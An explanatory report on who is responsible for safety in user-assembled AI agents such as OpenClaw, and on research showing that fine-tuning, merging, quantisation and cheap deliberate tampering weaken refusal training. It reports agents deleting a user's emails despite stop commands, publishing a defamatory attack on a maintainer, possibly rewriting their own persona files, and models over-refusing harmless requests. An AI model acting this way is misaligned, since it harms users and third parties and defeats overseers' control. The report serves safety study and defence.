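# Responsibility for the safety of AI systems that users assemble themselves

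## The parts of a user-assembled AI system and who makes them

A user-assembled AI system is one that its user puts together from components by several independent makers. The user, called the assembler, typically downloads a language model, often one that hobbyists have already altered, runs it on a home computer, and connects it to software that lets it read files, send messages and use the assembler's accounts. With a commercial chatbot, one company trains the model, runs it on its own servers, writes the software around it and can test the whole system before release. No company does all of this for an assembled system, so it is unclear who should have tested it and who is responsible for the damage when it fails.

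The best-known software for building such systems is OpenClaw, a free, open-source assistant that runs on the user's own device and takes requests through messaging apps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025, and it was called Clawdbot and Moltbot before it became OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. One measure of its growth is its number of stars, the bookmarks that users of the code-hosting site GitHub give to projects. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted 196,000 stars on 15 February, less than three months after the first code appeared. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report*, counted 337,000 on 26 March, and GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* gives about 388,000 for 26 August.

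Starring a project takes one click and doesn't install it, so these numbers measure interest better than use. Chen and colleagues also cite reports of more than 135,000 OpenClaw installations open to the public internet. That is closer to a count of users, though it leaves out private installations. None of the figures separates people who run a downloaded model from people who connect OpenClaw to a company's model over the internet. Many people do download models, however. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports over 3 million downloads a month for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone.

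### From the weights to the persona file

A language model consists mostly of weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The upstream developer, the organisation that trained and released the model, chose the training data and decided which requests the model should decline. After release, the developer can publish a better version but cannot alter copies that people have already downloaded.

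Many assemblers instead run a derivative model, made by changing the upstream developer's weights. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, for instance to make a model write better fiction. An adapter gets a similar effect from a small set of added weights. Merging combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, without further training. Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Different people can apply these steps in turn. One hobbyist can merge two fine-tunes whose makers have never heard of each other, and another can quantise the result and upload it to a model hub, a site such as Hugging Face where people publish and download models. Casper and colleagues observe that open-weight models often pass through many such stages, in different jurisdictions. This gives each participant a chance to introduce harmful behaviour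 and makes it harder to establish who is accountable.

A file of weights cannot generate text until a program called a runtime loads and runs it. The makers of a runtime (llama.cpp is a common one) cannot see what people do with it. The person assembling the system chooses the settings, including how much text the model can take in at a time.

The next part is the agent framework, software that lets a model call tools and act in repeated steps. The model proposes an action, the framework carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes another. OpenClaw is one such framework, and its developers write that it can read files, run commands, install plugins and use the network on a real machine. Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, had 933 contributors by OpenClaw's own count, 569 of them new to the project. Vincent Koc, chief architect at the foundation that looks after the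 software, told GitHub that a good proportion of the first-time contributions the project accepts come from people who are not developers. Some of them had an AI agent write the code and finished the change with a maintainer's help.

The assembler can then add skills, which are installable packages of instructions, and often code, that give the agent new abilities. Anyone can write one. Chen and colleagues counted more than 37,200 skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace, as of 26 March 2026. A skill's author can publish a new version at any time, and the assembler can edit the installed copy.

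The agent's memory and character sit in ordinary text files, which OpenClaw's documentation page *Agent workspace* describes. SOUL.md holds standing instructions on the agent's persona, tone and boundaries, and AGENTS.md holds its operating rules. The framework loads both at the start of every session. The agent's memory consists of daily logs and MEMORY.md, a longer-term file of facts and decisions meant to load only in the assembler's private sessions, not in group chats. By default, the framework shortens any standing file longer than 20,000 characters, so a rule in an overlong file may not reach the model.

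Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a guide by a university research group, says these files give a language model a persistent identity and memory, none of which is hard-coded. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* also describes SOUL.md and MEMORY.md files for Hermes Agent, another open-source framework.

Such files have several authors. The framework's developers supply a template, the assembler edits it, and the agent adds to its memory as it works. If the agent saves a summary of a stranger's email in its memory, content from that stranger also enters the system.

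Only the assembler has access to every part at once, but this access is of limited use. Nobody can tell how a model will behave by reading its weights, and few assemblers will study the code of a framework that has gone through more than 80,000 recorded changes.

### Where the safeguards sit

Safeguards against harmful behaviour can sit in the weights, on a provider's servers or in the surrounding software.

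An upstream developer can build safety into the weights through refusal training, which makes a model decline harmful requests, or by filtering the training data so that the model never learns certain dangerous knowledge. Both safeguards are included when a user downloads the model, but anyone who changes the weights can weaken them. Casper and colleagues note that even fine-tuning with harmless aims can make a model behave harmfully when it was fairly safe as released.

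Hosted safeguards run on the provider's servers. They include filters on requests and answers, monitoring for misuse, customer identity checks, and account bans. A provider that hosts its model can also withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to its GPT-4o model after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, because there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. They think it is worthwhile for developers to publish filters alongside open weights, but a user who has the model can easily switch the filter off.

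The surrounding software limits the agent through permissions, which determine what files, accounts and commands it may access; sandboxes, which confine it to a sealed-off part of the machine; and confirmation prompts, which hold an action until a human approves it. OpenClaw has all three. According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, however, sandboxing is off by default, and the agent's commands run on the host machine without prompts. Unless the assembler turns sandboxing on, the agent's tools can also reach files outside its working folder. The project's security guidance assumes one trusted operator per installation, which is reasonable for a personal assistant and leaves the assembler to set the limits. Steinberger told GitHub that it is hard to find a default both convenient and safe enough, and users complained when the maintainers tightened the restrictions on the agent's workspace.

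A user who downloads a model instead of calling it through a provider loses the provider's hosted safeguards. The safeguards in the weights remain in whatever state the last person to modify the model left them. The user also loses the permissions and prompts of the provider's own app, and has instead whatever protections the framework includes and whatever others they think to switch on. A user who connects OpenClaw to a hosted model keeps that provider's filters but still has to decide what the agent may do on the computer.

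Written rules, whether in a file or a chat, do not restrict what an agent can do, though they are easy to mistake for permission settings. According to OpenClaw's documentation, for example, the tools section of AGENTS.md is only guidance and does not control which tools the agent can use. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox. In posts that appear in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the framework condenses an overlong conversation to make room, and the instruction was lost. The agent began deleting emails. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*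 (2026), it continued despite repeated commands to stop, and Yue had to shut it down at the computer that hosted it.

Accounts differ on the damage. The database records an attempt to delete emails, but the researcher Kate Crawford said in a debate at the Mobile World Congress that the agent had deleted the entire inbox (Fortune, 2026). A confirmation prompt in the software would have held back the deletions regardless of what the model had retained.

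### Alignment, security and responsibility

Yue's case involved no outsider and is a matter of alignment, which is whether what a system tries to do matches what people want from it. Security concerns whether outsiders can take the system over, for instance through a malicious skill, and a secure system can still be poorly aligned. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, classed 49 as likely malicious.

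For example, the anonymous operator of an agent named MJ Rathbun ran it on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect anyone else. The agent offered code to matplotlib, a Python charting library, and Scott Shambaugh, one of its maintainers, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post attacking him, as Willison (2026) reported on 12 February. The post was about 1,100 words long and contained invented facts.

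Shambaugh later published the persona file, which the operator had shared, in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The file describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and tells it not to stand down when it is right, but it contains no request for harm and no sign of the usual tricks for getting round a model's refusals. The operator did not know when some of the more combative lines were added. The agent may have written them, since OpenClaw's default persona file invites the agent to revise it. The operator supervised the agent only lightly, and when it reported a comment on its work, usually answered along the lines of "you respond, dont ask me". Shambaugh gives 75 per cent odds that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved it, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an AI.

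The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also reports that the operator rotated between models from several companies. According to the operator, no one company had the full picture of what the agent was doing. Each company could apply any hosted safeguards only to the part of the activity that its own models handled.

Responsibility covers two duties. One is to prevent harm, by testing a part, warning about it or setting a permission. The other is to pay for harm once it has happened. These duties can fall on different people, and on people who did not cause the failure in the everyday sense. Labels such as "developer" and "deployer" are also hard to apply. The AI Incident Database lists Steinberger and other developers of agent systems as the alleged developers in Yue's case. It lists Yue both as a deployer and as one of those harmed. The entry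 does not name the model her agent was running or the company that trained it.

### The photo archive and the false accusation

A hypothetical case combines both kinds of damage. An assembler runs a quantised community merge in an open-source agent framework on a home computer, with two skills from a marketplace, a memory store and a persona file. One skill organises photos and the other publishes posts online. The agent deletes a photo archive that a relative shares with the assembler, and later publishes a false accusation against a stranger. Nobody ordered either act, and no outsider broke in. These are the contributors:

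| Contributor | What they supplied | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream developers | The original weights, with their refusal training | Future versions only |
| Fine-tuners | The altered models that went into the merge | Future versions only |
| Maker of the merge | The combined weights | Future versions only |
| Maker of the quantised copy | The file that the assembler downloaded | Future versions only |
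| Model hub | Hosting and search | Can remove the listing, but not existing copies |
| Runtime developers | The program that loads the model | Updates, if the assembler installs them |
| Framework maintainers and contributors | Tool access, default permissions, the template for the persona file | Updates, if the assembler installs them |
| Two skill authors | The photo skill and the posting skill | New versions, if the assembler installs them |
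| Skill marketplace | Hosting, search and any vetting | Can remove the listing, but not existing copies |
| Assembler | The choice of parts, the persona file, the permissions, access to the accounts | Everything on the computer |

The agent, rather than a person, wrote some of the memory and perhaps part of the persona file. The service that stored the photos and the site that carried the accusation were also involved in the events, but neither supplied a part of the AI system. The relative contributed access to the archive, and the stranger contributed nothing.

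Almost anyone in the table could have contributed to the outcome without knowing it. Fine-tuning or merging may have weakened the original refusal training. The photo skill may have made the agent more likely to clear out files, or compaction may have removed an instruction to ask first. A line about never backing down may have influenced the accusation. Any logs that could show what happened are on the assembler's computer, where neither the relative nor the stranger can see them. Shambaugh, who was in the stranger's position, had to rely on public timestamps, habits of style and the shape of the apostrophes to judge whether a person or a program had written the post about him.

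## What happens to safety training when users change the weights

Fine-tuning, merging and quantisation all change the weights that refusal training shaped, and may weaken a model's refusals without the user noticing.

In most experiments on this, researchers send a model a few hundred harmful requests and measure the share that it carries out. They then change the weights and send the same requests again. They usually use another language model to judge the answers.

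### Full fine-tuning and adapters

Full fine-tuning trains a model on example requests paired with the answers the fine-tuner wants, adjusting every weight to make such answers more likely. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that this weakens refusals even when the examples are harmless. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Qi's team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday questions and answers. Both models then gave more harmful responses on average than the originals.

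Very little fine-tuning can undo much of a model's safety training, even when the training examples are harmless. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two popular open-weight chat models, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, on harmless Alpaca examples. After 100 examples, the share of harmful requests that the Llama model carried out rose from 6.2 per cent to 75.4 per cent.

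They ran the same test with adapters. If W is one of the model's original tables of weights, the adapted table is

W′ = W + BA

where B is a tall, narrow table, A is a short, wide one, and training adjusts only these two. A table W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. With 32 columns in B and 32 rows in A, the setting that Guo and colleagues used, the adapter holds about 262,000, or 1.6 per cent as many. It can therefore change W only in a limited number of directions. The results below give the share of harmful requests that each model carried out.

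| Model and method | Before | After 100 harmless examples | After 5,000 harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, adapter | 6.2% | 2.4% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all weights | 7.3% | 63.6% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, adapter | 7.3% | 4.5% | 9.1% |

Adapters trained on 100 examples did not weaken the models' refusals, but training on 5,000 weakened Llama's a great deal and Qwen's very little. Fraser and colleagues also trained adapters, on about 14,600 examples each, and compliance with harmful requests rose substantially in every case. Using an adapter therefore doesn't guarantee that refusals will last, especially with a large dataset.

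The figures for full fine-tuning probably overstate what a careful hobbyist would see, because the training also damaged the model's general abilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, the Llama model dropped from 68.6 per cent to 55.0 after 100 examples and to 28.0 after 5,000, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Anyone who tried that last model would notice the damage. The adapter trained on 5,000 examples is more worrying because it still scored 65.3 per cent, so it would seem to work normally while carrying out nearly half of the harmful requests.

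*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) controlled for this by excluding any fine-tuned model that lost more than a tenth of its score on a harder version of the knowledge test. Training on harmless data still made models more harmful, both with full fine-tuning and with adapters. The study tried 40 training configurations for each combination of model and method and kept the most harmful result, so its scores show how bad an accident could be rather than the typical outcome.

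Chance also has a large effect on how safe a fine-tuned model is. Fraser and colleagues trained each of their models five times on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They then tested each version with 440 unsafe requests. In the most extreme case, versions of a small Llama model carried out between 73 and 82 per cent of them. Even a single model can give different answers to the same request. When a user asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, one fine-tuned model rebuked the user once and wrote the abuse another time. A hobbyist who tries a few harmful requests once and sees refusals has learned little about the model, and one test run is not enough to rank two derivatives whose scores are a few percentage points apart.

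Fraser and colleagues got a different result with GPT-4o-mini, which OpenAI lets customers fine-tune through its own service. The same kind of training made this model slightly safer by their measure. They infer that OpenAI has built safeguards into the service.

### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Training on harmless data might be expected to leave a model's refusals intact. Earlier research cited in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that removing a particular 3 per cent of a model's weights makes its safety collapse, while removing a similar share elsewhere leaves its abilities intact. This suggests that safety depends on a small number of directions, meaning particular combinations of changes to the weights. On average, a random change to n weights puts only a fraction d/n of its squared length into any given set of d directions. For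 a model with eight billion weights whose safety depended on a thousand directions, that would be one part in eight million.

Springer and colleagues offer a proof of how training can end up in those directions anyway. Let Δ be the total change in the weights. For small changes, the loss of safe behaviour is roughly

loss ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is a table that records how strongly the model's safe answers react to a change in each direction. The loss thus grows with the square of the distance moved along a sensitive direction. Fine-tuning on an unrelated task starts out in other directions, but each step alters the slope that the next step follows, so the path curves. If it curves towards the sensitive directions, the distance moved along them grows with the square of the training time t, as it does for a car that accelerates from rest. Squaring that distance makes the loss grow at least as fast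 as t⁴. Early in training, by this rule, twice as much training does sixteen times the damage.

The proof holds only if safety is concentrated in a few directions and the fine-tuning path curves towards them, and it does not show which datasets meet the second condition. It explains why a fine-tuner could see no harm for a while and then a sudden collapse in safety, and why checking that the first steps avoid the sensitive directions is not enough.

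Guo and colleagues think a fine-tuned model still detects that a request is harmful, but that this no longer determines how its answer begins. To test this, they copied the internal state of the original model's last layer, at the point where it chooses the first word of its answer, into the fine-tuned model. This restored 96.9 per cent of the original's preference for refusing. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples had made a model comply with harmful requests, ten safety examples were enough to bring that compliance back to zero. In one version, starting the answer with an apology cut compliance from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent. Such small interventions would probably not have worked if the model could no longer detect harmful requests.

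Some researchers had blamed weakened refusals on a few unusual training examples that conflict with them. Guo and colleagues used one of those researchers' methods to pick the 100 examples that conflicted least. The Llama model still carried out 53 per cent of harmful requests after training on those, compared with 76 per cent after training on a random 100. Avoiding the worst examples therefore reduces the problem but does not solve it.

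The unfamiliarity of the answers to the model may better predict how much training on them damages its safety training. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions in their two datasets but replaced the human answers with the model's own. Training on these answers did far less damage, although the method was otherwise the same. That makes sense if the damage comes from changing the weights, since a model needs little adjustment to produce answers it already tends to give.

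*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists other explanations. One is that refusal training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, which fits what Guo and colleagues saw. Another is that models tend to revert towards their original training, which used far more data than the safety training. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

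Fine-tuning can also cause misalignment beyond the training task, which is worse than weakened refusals. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code, and Fraser and colleagues report that it became misaligned on a range of questions unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. The insecure code was not harmless training data, but it was narrow and included no instructions to behave badly elsewhere.

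Emergent misalignment may matter more than lost refusals to someone assembling a personal agent. A model that no longer refuses does harm when someone asks it to, which most assemblers will not do, but a model with emergent misalignment can behave badly in response to an ordinary request. The usual tests consist of harmful requests, so they would be slow to reveal the problem. A fine-tuner could also introduce bad examples by accident, since few hobbyists will read every line of a dataset they have downloaded. Fraser and colleagues cite work by Bowen and colleagues in which a small percentage of harmful examples in an otherwise harmless dataset was enough to reduce safety.

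### Merging

Merging takes in two or more models that descend from the same base, works out how each one differs from that base, and adds a weighted sum of the differences back:

W_merged = W_base + λ₁(W₁ − W_base) + λ₂(W₂ − W_base)

The maker of the merge chooses λ₁ and λ₂, which set how much each model contributes.

Suppose that a model had only two weights. The first governs refusals, and the model refuses harmful requests whenever it is above 2. The second governs storytelling. (Real models spread each behaviour over a great many weights.) The base is (1, 1). Model A has had refusal training and is (5, 1), so it differs from the base by (4, 0). Model B is a storytelling fine-tune at (0, 2), a difference of (−1, 1). A merge that gives each a λ of 0.5 comes to

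(1, 1) + 0.5 × (4, 0) + 0.5 × (−1, 1) = (2.5, 1.5)

This model tells better stories than A and still refuses, but by a much smaller margin. If the maker gives priority to storytelling and uses 0.25 for A and 0.75 for B, the resulting model is (1.25, 1.75), which no longer refuses. Both models combine A and B, so testing A and B separately would not have revealed the difference.

The outcome also depends on how much training changed each model's weights. *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) describes merges of a model trained to refuse everything with one trained to classify inputs. The merged models always kept the refusals and largely lost the ability to classify, because the refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as the classification training. So a merged model can be too cautious to be useful, as well as too compliant.

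Experiments on whether merging damages safety have produced different results, apparently because they merged different kinds of models. According to *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Hammoud and colleagues found in 2024 that adding a misaligned model to aligned ones can compromise the merged model. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) reports tests of ten pairwise merges of task-specific models, at two sizes of Llama 2, in which the merged models carried out none of a standard set of harmful requests. Those models had all inherited their refusals from an aligned base. In the two-weight example, this is like starting from a base of (5, 1), so that refusals survive unless the differences push hard against them. The harmful requests in that test were also undisguised.

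Chat training can make a model's confidence less reliable, so some people merge a chat model with the raw base model it was trained from. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) tests this on a Gemma model and a Qwen model, across the whole range of mixtures. Scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the level of the raw base, while knowledge useful for building weapons stayed roughly flat. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk, because the raw base is already public and any mixture must be at least as safe. That is a fair point about a determined wrongdoer, who could download the base, but it is less reassuring for an assembler who expects a merged chat model to behave like a chat model. Mixing weights also doesn't guarantee that the result is at least as safe as the base, since a model with weights halfway between two others need not behave halfway between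 them.

Merging can also restore safety lost in fine-tuning, as in work cited by the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026). To predict whether a given merge will improve or weaken safety, its maker would need to know which earlier models each component came from, and the pages that describe derivative models often omit this.

### Quantisation

Quantisation rounds the weights of a finished model. Each weight can take one of 256 values with 8 bits, 16 with 4 bits, and four with 2 bits. The rounding can erase small changes made by refusal training. If training had moved a weight from 0.50 to 0.54, and the available values were 0.1 apart, the weight would return to 0.50.

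There is little evidence on how much quantisation affects safety. Fraser and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Kumar and colleagues suggesting that 2-bit models are easier to misuse than 4-bit or 8-bit ones. Their own experiments used only 4-bit models, and they list the level of quantisation among the things that still need testing. This gap matters because many home systems depend on quantised models, and testing the full-precision model does not show how a heavily quantised copy will behave.

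### Deliberate removal of refusals

Some people deliberately remove a model's refusals, which is cheap to do. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite work by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large model for its time, for less than $200 in computing costs. According to Fraser and colleagues, the resulting models refused about 1 per cent of unsafe instructions, while the originals had refused all of them.

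Newer models are no harder to alter. Hossain and colleagues tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had modified to resist tampering. They scored the models' answers from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they were. Under the most effective method, every model scored at least 0.74 and kept at least 90% of its knowledge score. Most of the models were small enough to run on a home computer, but shorter tests on models with 32 and 70 billion weights gave similar results.

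Refusal strength also varies a good deal between unmodified models. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before any modification, so an assembler who picks it starts with weak refusals.

### Published derivatives of Llama and Qwen

Researchers made most of these models for their experiments. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) instead tested models that other people had published for general use. They collected 2,688 derivatives of four popular base models from a January 2026 census of small models on Hugging Face. They narrowed these to 1,298 with a keyword filter on the models' descriptions, then hand-picked a varied set from the better-documented ones.

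The researchers tested nine models in the Llama-3.2-1B family and five in the Qwen3-1.7B family. Each family includes the official chat model, which served as the reference. The Llama family also includes Meta's raw base model from before chat training. The other seven Llama models and four Qwen models are derivatives. The researchers ran every model on 15 public benchmarks and combined the results into scores out of 100 for resisting harmful requests, resisting requests for help with cyberattacks, accepting harmless requests, and general ability. The table gives the change from the official chat model in two of these scores. A minus sign means that the derivative did worse.

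| Derivative | Purpose or training | Resisting harmful requests | Accepting harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.2-1B** | | | |
| Aegis-SFT-DPO | Conversation, trained on a content-safety dataset | −14.2 | −0.8 |
| Instruct-v2-FC | Calling software functions | −5.7 | −1.7 |
| code-instruct | Writing code | −3.1 | +12.6 |
| CyberXP_Agent | Assessing cyber threats | −2.0 | +10.3 |
| Abliterated | Removal of refusals | −1.9 | −2.0 |
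| APIGen-FC | Calling software functions | −1.1 | −0.9 |
| Vikhr-Instruct | Step-by-step reasoning | +6.2 | −0.5 |
| **Qwen3-1.7B** | | | |
| Sushi-Coder | Competitive programming | −13.5 | −9.0 |
| hh_harmful | Deliberately harmful data | −2.7 | −18.6 |
| DynaGuard | Screening content | +0.5 | −23.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-FC | Using tools | +18.5 | −29.7 |

Han and Takahashi report that resistance to harmful requests fell by an average of 4.9 points in the Llama group and rose by 0.7 in the Qwen group. Neither average is very informative. The Llama figure includes Meta's raw base model, which scored 17.5 points below the chat model and is not a hobbyist's fine-tune. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and without Aegis-SFT-DPO as well, it is about 1.3. The Qwen gain comes entirely from one model, and the other three lost 5.2 points on average. General ability fell more than safety did, by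 an average of over nine points in both groups.

A derivative's purpose is a poor guide to how it behaves. The Llama derivative that lost the most points was trained on a dataset about content safety, while the one whose maker set out to remove refusals lost less than two. Part of the reason may be that the official Llama chat model scored only 55.8, so there was less to remove. The researchers also began every test with the same instructions to refuse unsafe requests. This makes the comparison fair, but they note that it doesn't show how each model behaves with its own usual instructions. An assembler who writes a persona file may leave out the instructions to refuse.

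The size of these changes is uncertain too. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote, and all three agreed on only 22 per cent of them. Han and Takahashi therefore treat the figures as showing the direction of a change rather than its exact size. They also warn that their averages describe the models they studied, not those on Hugging Face as a whole, because they favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones. The pattern shifted again in smaller groups of larger models. Four derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B were slightly better on average at resisting harmful requests but 8.4 points worse at resisting requests for help with cyberattacks. Four derivatives of Qwen3.5-27B lost 2.3 points on harmful requests and nothing on cyberattacks.

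Toh and Jain argue that we can learn little about a released model's derivatives from a safety evaluation of the original. The measurements support this, though derivatives can be safer than the original as well as less safe.

### Fine-tunes that stay safe, and what refusal rates miss

Medical models are a good test of whether fine-tuning for a responsible purpose helps. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, April 2026) tested 72 language models by having each control a simulated robot in a hospital room with three patients, a nurse and a visitor. Each model received 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or to give one patient another's medicine, and could refuse or respond with a plan of action for the robot. Another language model judged whether each response broke the American Medical Association's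 principles of ethics. On average, 54.4 per cent of a model's responses did.

Fourteen of the 72 were medical fine-tunes, and seven of these had a lower rate of violations than their general-purpose counterparts. On average, the medical models' rate was 3.4 percentage points lower, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 45 per cent of the time. Medical fine-tuning may still have had an effect, but in different directions for different models. The UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their counterparts, while the Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at the smaller size and safer at the larger one. So some fine-tunes keep or improve safety, but an assembler can't tell which ones from the fact that they are medical.

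A further objection is that refusal is not the same as safety, since a model can score badly without doing much harm. Fraser and colleagues asked two fine-tuned models for insults to use on a relative at dinner. One produced a string of abuse and the other a mild remark about the economy, but the benchmark counted both as complying. A model may also comply because it has become too impaired to do anything else. When Hossain and colleagues removed their limit on how much ability a model could lose, some of the models that looked most harmful had been badly damaged. One of them, Qwen3-8B, had fallen from 59 to 18 per cent on the knowledge test, and it is doubtful that such a model could give a criminal much help.

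Counting every refusal as a success is the opposite error. Qwen3-1.7B-FC's score for resisting harmful requests rose by 18.5 points, but the model also became far more likely to refuse harmless ones. Nakao and Takemoto found a more extreme case when they added reminders to act responsibly to the prompts of their least safe models. The smaller MedGemma model's refusal rate for harmless instructions rose from 7 to 96 per cent. For this reason they, like Han and Takahashi, tested harmless requests as well as harmful ones. Across all 72 models, they found no link between obeying harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones, so the safer models' scores were not just the result of refusing everything.

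These objections are good reasons to measure more than refusals, but they do not explain away the damage from fine-tuning. The Llama adapter that carried out 45 per cent of harmful requests had kept nearly all of its general knowledge. Refusal rates have a more basic limit for someone building a personal agent, because they measure only how a model responds to harmful requests. Nobody made such a request in the photo archive case, so even if every model in the merge had a perfect refusal score, the assembler would not have known whether the agent would delete the photos.

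## Safeguards built to survive modification

An upstream developer can protect a model against later changes in three main ways: leaving dangerous material out of the training data, training the model to resist harmful fine-tuning, or supplying a repair for people whose changes have weakened it. A safeguard that a determined attacker can remove may still help a hobbyist who damages a model by accident, so each approach is worth assessing against both deliberate attacks and accidental damage.

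### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A language model learns most of what it knows from a large collection of text during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Later training teaches it to refuse harmful requests but leaves its dangerous knowledge in place, so anyone who undoes that training can get the knowledge. Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining text is meant to keep the model from learning it.

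O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested filtering biology relevant to weapons out of training data. Their filter first searches each document for technical terms from a list. About 92 per cent of documents pass this check and go straight into the training data. A small language model can then read the rest and add the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computation as the training. Their strictest filter skips the second check and removes every document that fails the first, including many harmless ones.

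The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The models trained on filtered data scored much lower on tests of the dangerous topics than the one trained on unfiltered data, and the researchers found no loss on tests of other knowledge, common sense and reading. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text on those topics. The models resisted this training for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after pretraining.

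Hobbyists are more likely to fine-tune on harmless text. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikipedia articles, the models showed no more knowledge of dangerous topics than before. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of dangerous topics, quickly stopped working after the same fine-tuning. Unrelated text can apparently restore knowledge that was suppressed but cannot add dangerous knowledge the model never learned.

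O'Brien and colleagues do not consider 10,000 steps a lot. Their attack took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, and anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They suspect good training data would be harder to obtain, since the research datasets and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on both papers, say it is unclear whether this difficulty would hold an attacker back.

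Removing whole documents from training data wastes useful text and can miss a dangerous sentence on an otherwise harmless page. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve the closely related field of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. Removing whole documents was less effective, with an equivalent fraction of about 1/30. Token filtering slightly reduced the model's ability in biology but did not measurably affect other subjects. It also made refusals easier to teach. After training to decline medical questions, the filtered model did so twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing noticeably more of the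 other questions.

Without that extra training, a filtered model may fail to detect questions it lacks the knowledge to answer, so an assembler who asks about a filtered subject could get a false answer instead of a refusal. Some of the answers that Rathi and Radford's models gave to medical questions were mostly coherent but false, such as the claim that dry lips can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease.

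Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined document filtering with active suppression. In simplified form, an ordinary training step changes the weights θ to reduce the model's error L in predicting text:

θ ← θ − η∇L(ordinary text)

Here ∇L is the direction in which the error rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. After every 50 such steps, Glarou and Jaggi took one step the other way, using medical text that the filter had removed:

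θ ← θ + cη∇L(medical text)

This makes the model worse at predicting medical text, and c sets the size of this effect. They then measured how much medical text each model had to be retrained on before it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives their results for models with about one billion weights. The last two columns compare each model with the unfiltered one before retraining, and a plus sign means more errors.

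| Method | Medical tokens needed to undo it | Change in error on general text | Change in error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing documents | 0.10 million | −0.02 | +0.44 |
| Removing documents, then unlearning after pretraining | 0.15 million | +0.06 | +1.13 |
| Removing tokens | 0.23 million | +0.06 | +1.01 |
| Removing documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million | +0.01 | +0.59 |

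At roughly three-quarters of a word per token, undoing the document filter took about one book's worth of text, and undoing the suppression took about twenty books' worth, which is a big improvement but still a small obstacle. The advantage over filtering alone grew from threefold in the smallest model to twentyfold in this one, the largest that Glarou and Jaggi tested. Both amounts of text are far below the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood. But the tests differ, and a model can probably relearn the wording of medical papers sooner than it can learn the facts needed for expert questions.

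Filtering has a more basic limit in a system with tools. Filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them 1,000 questions together with research abstracts that contained the answers. An agent with web search or a folder of papers could find such passages itself. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences held up when models were fine-tuned and then given the same open-book test. The researchers note that a person with a search tool could look the information up directly, which limits how much the model adds. A model that knows the subject may search better than one that does not, as human experts do, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

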